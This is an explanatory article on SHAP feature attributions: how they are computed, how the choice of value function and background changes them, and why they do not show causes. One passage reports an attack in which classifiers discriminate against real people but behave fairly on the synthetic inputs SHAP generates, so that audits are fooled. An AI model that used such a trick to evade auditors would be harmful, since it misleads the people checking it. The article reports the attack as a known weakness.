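# SHAP explanations of black-box classifiers: whether they can be trusted, and what clustering them reveals

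## What a SHAP value is and what it is used for

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. For one sample, such as a patient or a loan applicant, it divides the difference between the model's output and the model's average output among the input features. Each feature's share is its SHAP value, and the shares together form the sample's SHAP vector. Lundberg and Lee introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), using a rule from game theory to divide the difference.

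A classifier assigns samples to classes, for instance pneumonia or no pneumonia. If it is a short decision tree, anyone can follow the branches from a patient's features to the predicted class. A black-box classifier is too large or complicated for people to follow in this way. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes a model of death risk, built from the records of 14,407 Americans, that adds up the outputs of 6,765 decision trees. Each tree is at most four questions deep and easy to read, but nobody can follow all of them together. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Ferry use "transparency" only for models that people can inspect directly, and "explainability" for techniques that produce reasons afterwards. SHAP is an explainability technique, and Vidal and Ferry warn that explanations of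 this kind can mislead.

Many classifiers compute a score in log-odds and then convert it to a probability. The log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so 0 corresponds to 50%, 2 to about 88% and 4 to about 98%. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so contributions can add up without pushing a probability past 100%. The drawback is that equal steps in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts. Going from 0 to 2 raises it by about 38 percentage points, while going from 2 to 4 raises it by only about 10.

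If the score were a weighted sum of the features, it would be easy to divide. Each feature would receive its weight times the difference between its value and its average. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) shows that the most common form of SHAP gives exactly this result for such models. Dividing the score is harder when features interact. For example, if fever raises the score only in patients who also have an opacity on the chest X-ray, the increase depends on both findings, so a rule is needed to split it between them.

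### The formula, the value function and the background data

The rule comes from Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to share the proceeds of a joint effort. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit $v(S)$ depends on which set $S$ of employees turns up for work. Let the employees arrive one at a time, and credit each with the rise in profit at the moment of arrival. The amount depends on who is already there, so average it over every possible order of arrival. With features in place of employees, and $N$ for the set of all $d$ features, the share of feature $i$ is

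$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the change from adding feature $i$ to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

A company can open with half its staff, but most classifiers cannot run on half their inputs. Something has to stand in for the missing features, and the value function $v$ is the rule that settles what the model outputs when only the features in $S$ are known. The usual rule borrows the missing values from a collection of other samples, the background data $B$:

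$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{z\in B} f(x_S,\,z_{N\setminus S}).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the sample being explained, and $z$ is one background sample. To compute $v(S)$, the software keeps the values in $x$ for the features in $S$, copies the rest from $z$, runs the model on the combined sample, and averages the output over the background samples. With no features known, $v(\varnothing)$ is the model's average output on the background data. With all features known, $v(N)$ is the model's prediction for $x$. This version, called interventional SHAP, fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, whereas conditional SHAP uses values that are likely given the known ones.

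The background can be a single reference sample, but Chen and colleagues show that the SHAP values can then depend on how features are coded. In their example, a linear model includes sex as a feature and the reference sample is all zeros. If 0 means male, a man's sex receives a SHAP value of 0. If the model is recoded so that 1 means male, his sex receives −10, though no prediction has changed. Averaging over many real samples avoids the arbitrary all-zero reference, but the SHAP values still depend on which samples are used. An old man's SHAP values explain why his risk differs from everyone else's if the background is the whole population, but why it differs from his peers' if the background is old men. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the background as part of the definition of a SHAP value, so the different values that different backgrounds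 give can all be correct, and the differences between them are not approximation errors.

Four properties recommend Shapley's rule:

- The values sum to the prediction minus the average: $\sum_i \phi_i = f(x)-v(\varnothing)$. Nothing remains unexplained and nothing counts twice.
- Two features that make the same change to every set they could join receive equal credit.
- A feature that changes nothing, whatever set it joins, receives zero.
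- If a model is the sum of two others, its SHAP values are the sums of theirs.

No other rule has all four properties, as Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) recall in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a slightly different list, which includes consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's SHAP value must not fall. An older shortcut for trees violated consistency by giving less credit to features near the root, even where every feature mattered equally.

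The uniqueness proof takes the value function $v$ as given, so it doesn't determine how to fill in an absent feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice. It also affects the zero-credit property, which applies only to features that never change $v$. A feature that the model ignores always gets zero credit under interventional SHAP, but it may get some credit under other value functions.

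### A worked example

Suppose a classifier for pneumonia uses two features, $a$ for "opacity present" and $b$ for "fever present", each 0 or 1, and computes the log-odds $2a+2ab$. An opacity adds 2, and fever adds another 2 only when there is an opacity. The background is a single patient with neither finding, $(0,0)$, and the patient to explain has both, $(1,1)$. The value function then has four entries.

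| Known features | Input to the classifier | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0) | 0 |
| opacity | (1,0) | 2 |
| fever | (0,1) | 0 |
| opacity and fever | (1,1) | 4 |

The two features can be added in either order. If opacity comes first, it raises the log-odds from 0 to 2, and fever then raises them from 2 to 4, so each contributes 2. If fever comes first, it contributes 0 and opacity then contributes 4. Averaging over the two orders gives opacity $(2+4)/2=3$ and fever $(2+0)/2=1$. These values sum to 4, the prediction minus the background output.

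Fumagalli and colleagues use a formula that gives the same SHAP values and shows how the interaction is divided. It writes $v$ as a sum of separate effects, one for each group of features, and splits each effect equally among the features in its group. Here opacity has an effect of 2 on its own, and opacity and fever have a joint effect of 2, so opacity gets 2 + 1 = 3 and fever gets 1. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues also compute SHAP interaction values, which report the main and joint effects separately: 2 for opacity, 0 for fever and 2 for the pair.

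The opacity's SHAP value of 3 is the average of two changes in the log-odds, and is easy to misread as the size of either one. Removing the opacity from this patient lowers the log-odds by 4, from 4 to 0, while adding an opacity to the background patient raises them by 2. Fever's SHAP value of 1 is also an average. Fever raises the log-odds by 2 in a patient with an opacity and has no effect in a patient without one, so changing fever alone never changes the log-odds by 1.

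SHAP values also depend on the background data. Adding a second background patient who has both findings raises the average output to 2. The prediction for the patient being explained is still 4, but the SHAP values become 1.5 for opacity and 0.5 for fever. If every background patient has both findings, both values are zero, because the average output equals the patient's prediction.

### How software computes the values

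The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. Two features give four sets, and thirty give more than a billion, so practical algorithms either exploit the structure of the model or use only a sample of the sets.

TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate SHAP values. A tree's output depends only on which leaf a sample reaches, and only the features on the path to a leaf determine whether a sample reaches it, so the algorithm can work out each leaf's contribution without listing every subset of features. The fourth property then lets it add the results over all the trees. One version runs through the background samples and gives exact interventional values. The other, path-dependent TreeSHAP, needs no background samples. Where a tree splits on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the proportion of training samples that went that way.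 *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) reports that the path-dependent version is the most widely used because it is fast, even though it can give different explanations for two trees that compute the same function. Chen and colleagues class it as a biased estimate of conditional SHAP, with no random error. Wettenstein and colleagues made it up to ten times faster on ordinary processors by rewriting the Shapley sum as an integral that can be computed to machine precision with eight evaluation points. The new code is now the standard implementation in XGBoost, a leading package for training tree models, according to its *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)* release notes.

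Kernel SHAP works with any model because it needs only the outputs. It samples sets of features, computes $v(S)$ for each from the background data, and fits a linear regression that predicts $v(S)$ from which features are present. The coefficients are the SHAP values if each set is given the weight $(d-1)/\bigl[\binom{d}{|S|}|S|(d-|S|)\bigr]$. This weighting favours very small and very large sets, where the effect of a single feature is easiest to isolate. With ten features, a set of one counts 70 times as much as a set of five. The result would be exact if the regression included every possible set, but sampling adds random error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Drawing each set together with its complement reduces this error considerably. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that this works because the Shapley value does not depend on any part of $v$ that is the same for a set and its complement,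 and pairing removes that part from the regression. Their estimator builds on this result and had the best average rank across eight benchmark tasks.

Lundberg and Lee devised Deep SHAP for neural networks by adapting an earlier technique, DeepLIFT. It breaks the network into small components whose SHAP values are easy to compute, and turns each of these values into a multiplier, the credit per unit of change in the component's input. It then chains the multipliers together layer by layer, from the output back to the input features, much as calculus chains derivatives. One pass takes little more computation than running the network, and later versions average over many background samples. Because the chaining treats the network as linear between components, the results are approximations even when the background is fixed, and Chen and colleagues note that the resulting bias does not average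 out.

### Reading a waterfall plot

A waterfall plot is the usual way to show one sample's SHAP values. It starts at the bottom from the average output on the background data. Each row above adds a bar for one feature, red and pointing right for a positive value, blue and pointing left for a negative one. Each bar begins where the one below it ended, and the last bar ends at the prediction. The largest values are at the top. For the patient in the worked example, the plot starts at 0, fever raises the total to 1, and opacity raises it to 4.

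The points in between are not predictions. For example, the plot passes through 1 after fever, but the classifier outputs 0 for a patient who has fever alone. A blue bar means only that the feature lowered the score, and the final probability can still be well above 50%.

The SHAP documentation page *waterfall plot* explains a model that predicts from census data whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. For an XGBoost classifier, the horizontal axis is in log-odds by default, and the plot shows at most ten rows, with the smallest features combined into one row. In the example, a capital gain of 2,174 dollars sharply lowers the prediction, which looks odd. The plot cannot explain why, because it covers one person and does not show how a different capital gain would have changed the prediction. A scatter plot over many people shows that the model gives lower predictions for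 small capital gains than for none. The documentation leaves open whether this pattern reflects real incomes or is an accident of a hastily trained model.

### What people use SHAP for

One use of SHAP values is to justify a decision to the person it affects. Chen and colleagues link the demand for explanations to the European Union's data protection regulation and to the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a credit model turns down an applicant named Alice. The explanation lists the size of the loan, her existing credit lines and the loan's duration. Alice will naturally read it as a list of things to change before applying again, but the SHAP formula doesn't guarantee that changing them would help.

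Engineers use SHAP to find faults. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues trained a model on hospital records to predict how long a procedure would take, and then simulated three years of use. They used SHAP to divide the model's error, rather than its output, among the features. When they deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms, the change wasn't visible in the overall error, but the share of the error attributed to one of the rooms jumped immediately. The same plots also showed a fault the researchers had not introduced, a temporary misconfiguration of the medical records that affected the feature for general anaesthesia. This use of SHAP is especially convincing because the researchers could check each alarm against the hospital's records.

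Medical researchers also use SHAP values to form hypotheses about disease. In the death-risk model, high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people than in older ones, and the gap in risk between men and women was widest at 60. In a second model, of patients with chronic kidney disease, a high level of urea in the blood had a larger effect on the prediction when the white blood cell count was also high, which fits the idea that inflammation speeds the loss of kidney function. The models learned these patterns from observational data, so any hypothesis the patterns suggest still needs a study to test it.

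Two patients can receive the same log-odds for different reasons, one because of an opacity and the other because of a blood test. Their SHAP vectors will then differ. In *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, Lin and Fukuyama (2025) group samples with similar SHAP vectors to identify the different ways a model reaches the same output.

The use of SHAP varies by field. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* (2026), a review, found 22 studies that used an explanation method, 21 of which used SHAP. In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (2026), only 9 of 61 studies used SHAP, while 45 used plain rankings of feature importance. Many medical studies use no explanation method. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found one in only 40 of 213 studies.

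### Three senses of "trustworthy"

People who ask whether they can trust a SHAP explanation may have any of three things in mind.

Trusting a SHAP explanation may mean believing that it is true of the model. In the worked example, the classifier does respond to opacity, and anyone can confirm this by changing that input and watching the output. Trust in this sense concerns the software, specifically whether the value function represents the model fairly and whether the algorithm computed the values accurately.

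People who call a SHAP explanation correct may mean that the feature matters in the world, for example to the disease or to the repayment of the loan. Interventional SHAP changes the model's inputs, not the patient, a distinction on which Chen and colleagues insist. Sarpong and Commey add that attributions are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and the data even more rarely satisfy. Suppose a classifier has learned to associate one hospital's X-ray marker with pneumonia because that hospital takes sicker patients. A large SHAP value for the marker would describe the model accurately, but it would not be evidence that the marker has anything to do with the lungs.

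Or they may mean that it is useful to the reader. Learning about the marker would help an engineer, but a doctor who mistook it for a clinical finding would be worse off than with no explanation. Lundberg and Lee tested SHAP on people by describing a sickness score that was 5 for fever or cough alone but only 2 for both together, and asking 30 online workers to divide the 2 points between the symptoms. The workers' most common answer agreed with SHAP much better than with rival methods. This suggests that SHAP's division seems natural to people who already understand a toy model, but the experiment did not test whether it helps anyone make a decision. Clinical studies have rarely tested this either. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* (2026), a review in which SHAP was the most frequent explanation method, found that researchers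 mostly used such methods to rank features over all patients, and that few studies connected an explanation to a treatment decision or to what clinicians did. The review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) found seven studies that used SHAP among 169 on kidney disease, and concluded that including an explanation method did not in itself make the explanations clinically meaningful, stable or useful.

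## Whether a SHAP value shows that the model, or the disease, depends on a feature

Fever is more common in people with pneumonia than in people without it, so the two are statistically associated. But fever doesn't cause pneumonia, and lowering a patient's temperature with a drug doesn't treat the infection. Whether a classifier relies on fever is a separate question. It does if changing only the fever entry changes its output.

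The features a model relies on are often different from those associated with the disease or those that cause it. A classifier can ignore fever, even though fever is associated with the disease, because a blood test already carries the same information. It can also rely on a feature that has no association with the disease. SHAP software calculates its values from the model's outputs and data on the features, without using the true diagnosis. A SHAP value therefore cannot show by itself that a feature is associated with the disease, let alone that it causes the disease.

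What a SHAP value can show about the model depends on how the value function fills in the absent features. Interventional and conditional SHAP give the same values when the features are independent, but medical features rarely are. For example, the cognitive test scores in Alzheimer's records are strongly correlated.

### The copied-feature example

The extreme case of correlation is a feature that copies another, as when a database holds the same test result in two columns. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum work through this case in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). Their model, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, ignores $x_2$. The two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability one half. For the sample $(1,1)$ the prediction is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two features' attributions must sum to 0.5.

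| Known features | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where $x_2$ is known and $x_1$ is not. Interventional SHAP then draws $x_1$ from the whole population, where 0 and 1 are equally common, and the average output is 0.5. Conditional SHAP takes account of the fact that $x_1$ must be 1 whenever $x_2$ is 1, so the output is 1. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can arrive gives, for interventional SHAP,

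$$\phi_1=\tfrac12[(1-0.5)+(1-0.5)]=0.5,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12[(0.5-0.5)+(1-1)]=0,$$

and for conditional SHAP,

$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12[(1-0.5)+(1-1)]=0.25.$$

Interventional SHAP assigns zero to any feature that the model ignores, so an exact interventional value other than zero proves that the model relies on the feature. But a value of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature. In a linear model, for instance, a feature with a large weight receives zero for any patient whose value is average.

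Conditional SHAP measures how much learning a feature's value changes the model's expected output. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, learning either one is equally informative, so they share the credit equally whether the model is $f=x_1$ or $f=x_2$. Conditional SHAP values therefore cannot show which of the two features a model uses.

The same thing happens with real records. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index a value of zero for everyone. Conditional SHAP gave it some of the credit because it is correlated with features the model uses, and the other features became less important in comparison. Chen,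 Janizek and colleagues suggest that if a lender removes ethnicity from a model but keeps features that together reveal it, conditional SHAP could expose the hidden dependence, although they concede that a simple correlation analysis can do so too.

Users of tree models need to know which version of SHAP they are using. Path-dependent TreeSHAP is considered an estimate of conditional SHAP, but it cannot give credit to features that the trees never use, because it has no information about them. For a tree that splits only on $x_1$, it returns 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for the other feature, the same values as interventional SHAP.

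### Inputs that never occur

Interventional SHAP has the drawback that it can run the model on combinations of feature values that no sample has. In the small table, for example, the software finds $v$ when only $x_2$ is known by running the model on $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, which never occur together. The answer is sensible here because the model is so simple. A flexible model trained on real data was not trained on such combinations, and its output for them may be almost anything.

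Suppose another model computes $x_1+10x_1(1-x_2)$. Its output is 0 at $(0,0)$ and 1 at $(1,1)$, so it agrees with $f=x_1$ on every sample that can occur. Its output at the impossible point $(1,0)$ is 11. The interventional SHAP values at $(1,1)$ change from 0.5 to 3 for $x_1$ and from 0 to −2.5 for $x_2$, while the conditional values remain 0.25 and 0.25. The interventional values correctly describe the model, since changing $x_2$ alone would change the output from 1 to 11, but they don't help explain any prediction the model will make in practice.

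Impossible combinations of feature values arise easily. In census data, interventional SHAP can combine "never married" from one person with "husband" from another (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019, *Asymmetric Shapley values*). If one feature is the product of two others, almost any replacement value for it will no longer equal their product (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*). Body mass index poses the same problem in medical data because it is calculated from height and weight.

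The weakness also allows deliberate deception. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate illegally against real people but behave differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP creates. The SHAP values then make the models look fair, which would mislead an auditor who relied on them about how the models treat real people.

### Arguments over which version to use

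Lundberg and Lee defined the value function as a conditional expectation and used the interventional calculation as a convenient approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately. Janzing and colleagues argue that this was a mistake and that the interventional calculation was already the right quantity.

Their argument is about causes, but only inside the computer. They distinguish a feature of a real person from the number that someone enters into the algorithm. The numbers are normally the same, but a user could enter a different one. Whatever causes what in the world, the entered numbers cause the output. If a user sets some of them by hand, the others are unaffected and keep their usual joint distribution. In the notation of Judea Pearl, where $do$ means setting a value by intervention, this gives

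$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{N\setminus S})].$$

The right-hand side is the interventional value function. Here $Y$ is the algorithm's output, not the patient's disease, so the argument neither requires nor provides any knowledge of how the disease works.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, where they defined a feature's correct share as its weight times its distance from the average. In one, they drew four features at random from 10,299 smartphone recordings of human activity, trained a model to predict one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. Interventional SHAP came closer to the correct shares than conditional SHAP did. This is weak evidence for their position, because their definition of the correct share is also the formula for interventional SHAP in a linear model, so conditional SHAP could not have come closer. The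 causal argument is much stronger, provided that the question is about the model.

Kumar and colleagues think that both versions have serious problems. They object to the impossible inputs of interventional SHAP, and also to the way conditional values depend on which features the analyst chooses to list. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a patient has both an opacity and a fever, and 0 otherwise, and that each finding is present in half of all patients, independently of the other. For a patient with both, the SHAP values are 0.375 each. If the analyst lists fever twice, as a nurse's note and as a thermometer reading that always agree, the patients and predictions stay the same, but the conditional values change. By Kumar and colleagues' formulas, the value of opacity rises to about 0.417, and each fever column gets about 0.167, or 0.333 together. They point out that two fairness audits of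 the same model could therefore reach different results if only one included a harmless-looking feature that perfectly tracks a sensitive one.

Conditional SHAP is also hard to compute, because every set of known features needs its own estimate of how the remaining features are distributed. The analyst must model relationships among the features that the classifier may never have learned, and errors in this second model affect the explanation.

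Some of Kumar and colleagues' objections apply even if the features are independent. One of their examples is a model with a single feature, $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and a person with $x=1$ scores 2, so the SHAP value of $x$ for that person is +2. That person might conclude that a higher $x$ would raise the score, but 2 is the maximum, so any change in $x$ lowers it. The model relies on $x$, but the SHAP value compares the person's score with the average and does not show how the score would change if $x$ changed. Impossibility theorems extend this kind of limit to much larger classes of models.

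Chen, Janizek and colleagues take a position between these. They argue that an explanation meant to be "true to the model" calls for interventional SHAP, and one meant to be "true to the data" calls for conditional SHAP. They tested each case with an experiment.

To test whether SHAP values show what a model depends on, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on a large set of loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and then set them to the population average one at a time, up to ten features. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted log-odds of default far more than following the conditional one, because the conditional ranking included features that were merely correlated with the ones the model used. The experiment confirms that interventional values reflect how much the model relies on each feature,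 though for a linear model this follows almost directly from the formula. It measured only the model's prediction. An applicant who changed the same features in real life might be no more likely to repay, and often could not change one without changing others.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated a response to a drug by adding up 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise, so they knew which genes were the true causes. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. If the lasso kept the wrong gene, interventional SHAP gave no credit to the right one. Conditional SHAP spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes at every position in the ranking. They got similar results faster by keeping interventional SHAP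 and replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating conditional SHAP values took six hours on a laptop.

Conditional SHAP doesn't identify causes, although calling it "true to the data" can suggest that it does. It did better because it credits every gene in a correlated group, including those that have no effect on the drug response. That is useful for choosing genes to test in the laboratory, where missing a true cause is worse than including a false one. The simulation was also favourable, since all 40 causes were among the measured genes.

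*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) also makes the choice depend on the purpose, and adds a third option for when the analyst knows something about causes in the world. It calls this option "interventional", which can be confusing because the SHAP software uses that word for what the paper calls "marginal".

### Adding a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use one to decide how the absent features should respond when the known ones are set. Their value function is

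$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)],$$

which resembles Janzing and colleagues' formula, except that $do$ now means changing the feature in the world. If season affects temperature, setting the season to winter makes the absent temperature colder. Setting the temperature leaves the season alone.

Heskes and colleagues divide each feature's contribution into a direct effect, which comes from entering the feature's value into the model, and an indirect effect, which comes from the changes the feature causes in other features. Interventional SHAP includes only direct effects, so a gene that affects a disease entirely through a blood marker will have a value of zero if the model uses the marker but not the gene.

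Frye and colleagues' asymmetric Shapley values use causal knowledge differently. They keep the conditional value function but change which feature orderings count. In the main version, an ordering counts only if causes come before their effects, so a cause gets credit for everything it reveals about its effects, and each effect gets credit only for what it adds. Frye and colleagues deliberately give up the symmetry property, the rule that features with equal contributions receive equal credit, because when one feature fully determines another, an analyst may want the cause to get all the credit.

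The copied-feature example shows how much the graph matters. The model is still $f=x_1$ and the sample is still $(1,1)$. Each cell gives the values attributed to $x_1$ and $x_2$, in that order.

| Why $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal | Interventional | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |
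| a hidden factor causes both | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The data are identical in all three rows, so the user has to know from some other source which row applies, no matter how much data there is on these two features. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, asymmetric values give all the credit to $x_2$, which the model ignores. That is reasonable for identifying root causes but wrong for identifying which features the model relies on. With a hidden common cause, setting $x_2$ would not change $x_1$, so causal Shapley values correctly give $x_2$ no credit. Asymmetric values still give it half, because they use ordinary correlations wherever the user has not supplied a causal order.

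Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of bicycle hire in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Interventional SHAP explains both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature, although 13 degrees is cool for early October and mild for December. Asymmetric Shapley values attribute the predictions mostly to season, and causal Shapley values attribute them to both season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues find the causal version the most natural and support this with psychological theories of how people explain events. They did not test it on users, and they say such studies are still needed.

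Researchers rarely have a complete causal graph, and even with one they cannot always calculate the effect of an intervention from observational data. Heskes and colleagues therefore ask the user only to sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order (for instance, season before weather), and say whether the features within each group are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. The software then estimates the distributions from training data, and in the bicycle example it assumed that they were normal. Asymmetric values need only a partial causal order, and the user can start with a single known cause.

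Frye and colleagues tried this on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before features such as education, marital status and occupation. Sex had a fairly small conditional value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts several of the later features. It accounted for about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy, which is substantial because always predicting the more common class would be right 76% of the time. The result depends on the order that Frye and colleagues supplied, and Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation.

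Heskes and colleagues found an extreme case of this sensitivity. In it, a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise. When the output is 1, each feature gets a value of 1/4. If the user declares that the first feature comes before the second, the asymmetric values change to 0 and 1/2 even if the causal link between the features has zero strength, while causal Shapley values stay the same.

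Causal Shapley values measure a feature's effect on the prediction, and interpreting this as an effect on the disease requires a further assumption. If a pneumonia classifier relies on fever, fever will have a nonzero causal Shapley value even if the user's causal graph of the features is correct. Lowering the patient's temperature would lower the predicted risk, but the patient would still have pneumonia. To learn what causes the disease, a researcher has to include the disease in the causal analysis, and that analysis does not need SHAP.

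### Suppressor variables

A model can have good reason to rely on a feature that is unrelated to the outcome if that feature helps it interpret another one. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example in which sex is the suppressor. A blood marker rises with a disease, and its normal level differs between the sexes, but the disease is equally common in both. Sex alone doesn't help predict the disease, but it does help in interpreting the marker, because the model can subtract the normal level for the patient's sex.

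For example, let the disease signal $z$ be 1 in ill patients and −1 in healthy ones. Let the noise $\eta$ be the sex-specific baseline, 1 for one sex and −1 for the other, with all four combinations of $z$ and $\eta$ equally common. The features are the measured marker, $x_1=z+\eta$, and the baseline, $x_2=\eta$. The model $x_1-x_2$ recovers $z$ perfectly, which no model can do from the marker alone. Its average output is 0, and its SHAP values for two ill patients are as follows.

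| Ill patient | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high-baseline sex | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| low-baseline sex | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

For the patient with the low baseline, interventional SHAP gives sex all the credit for the diagnosis and the marker none. The marker reading is exactly average for the population and is a sign of disease only because the patient belongs to the sex with lower readings. Conditional SHAP gives sex half the credit. If only the marker reading of 0 is known, illness and health are equally likely, and learning the patient's sex then determines the diagnosis. A doctor who took either explanation as information about the disease would wrongly conclude that belonging to this sex raises the risk.

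Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a more general version. The noise in the two features is normally distributed with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and only $x_1$ contains the signal. The best possible classifier gives $x_1$ a weight $\alpha$ and the suppressor a weight $-\alpha c s_1/s_2$. The interventional SHAP value of the suppressor is

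$$\phi_2=-\alpha c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2,$$

which is zero for every patient only if the noise is uncorrelated. The conditional value is more complicated and depends on $x_1$ as well, but it also gives the suppressor credit. Ignoring all but the top-ranked features does not solve the problem. In one of their settings, with $c=0.8$, $s_1^2=0.8$ and $s_2^2=0.5$, the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in size than that of the informative feature, and in others it is more than twice as large.

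Some methods do give the suppressor zero. One divides up $R^2$, which measures how well the features account for the outcome, instead of a single patient's prediction. Another, the linear activation pattern, takes the covariance of each feature with the model's output. In the marker example, the output equals the disease signal, which is unrelated to sex, so sex has zero covariance with the output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) likewise summarises the results as showing that many popular methods credit suppressors, and that whether Shapley values do so can depend on the value function.

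Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested how serious the problem is by generating data in which they knew which pixels depended on the class. They made 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. Each image had 8 by 8 pixels and belonged to one of two classes. The class affected pixels in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right corners, and every pixel had correlated noise. A linear classifier could therefore use the upper right corner to subtract the distractor from the upper left one. They trained classifiers on 800 images from each dataset and kept 200 for validation. At the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost always right.

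They then scored each explanation method by how well it separated the pixels that differed between the classes from the rest. For SHAP they used an option that accounts for correlations between features. In an example dataset, SHAP still gave significant importance to the upper right corner even at the strongest signal, and its overall performance across the datasets was moderate. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one sample, levelled off at about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linear activation patterns came close to perfect. The test was deliberately simple, with linear classifiers and artificial images, so its scores don't carry over to hospital data. But it does show that SHAP can credit suppressors even in an easy problem and even when it accounts for correlations.

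In SHAP's defence, the classifier does use the upper right corner, and changing those pixels would change its output. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept this. They separate the features that influence a model from those that are statistically related to the outcome, and they put the suppressor only in the first group. Their scoring rule counts any credit for a suppressor as an error because they think readers take "important" to mean "related to the outcome". But an auditor may want to know whether a diagnostic model uses a patient's sex. Interventional SHAP gives the right answer to that question, while a method with a perfect score on this test would give sex no credit if it were a suppressor, even though the model used it.

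Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues note that their example is artificial in one respect, because real suppressors are seldom completely unrelated to the outcome. When suppressors are even weakly related to it, it is unclear how much importance they should receive. An analyst can at least compare a feature's SHAP values with the feature's own association with the diagnosis. If the SHAP values are large and the association is close to zero, the feature may be a suppressor, or it may matter only in combination with other features.

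### How published studies read SHAP values

Researchers often draw conclusions that SHAP can't support. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. About 42.5% of them treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data, although the methods describe only the model. One study took SHAP values to show which smartphone features customers prefer, and another took them to show what drives hotel guests' satisfaction. The 42.5% includes claims about association as well as causation, so the share of studies that made causal claims can be no higher.

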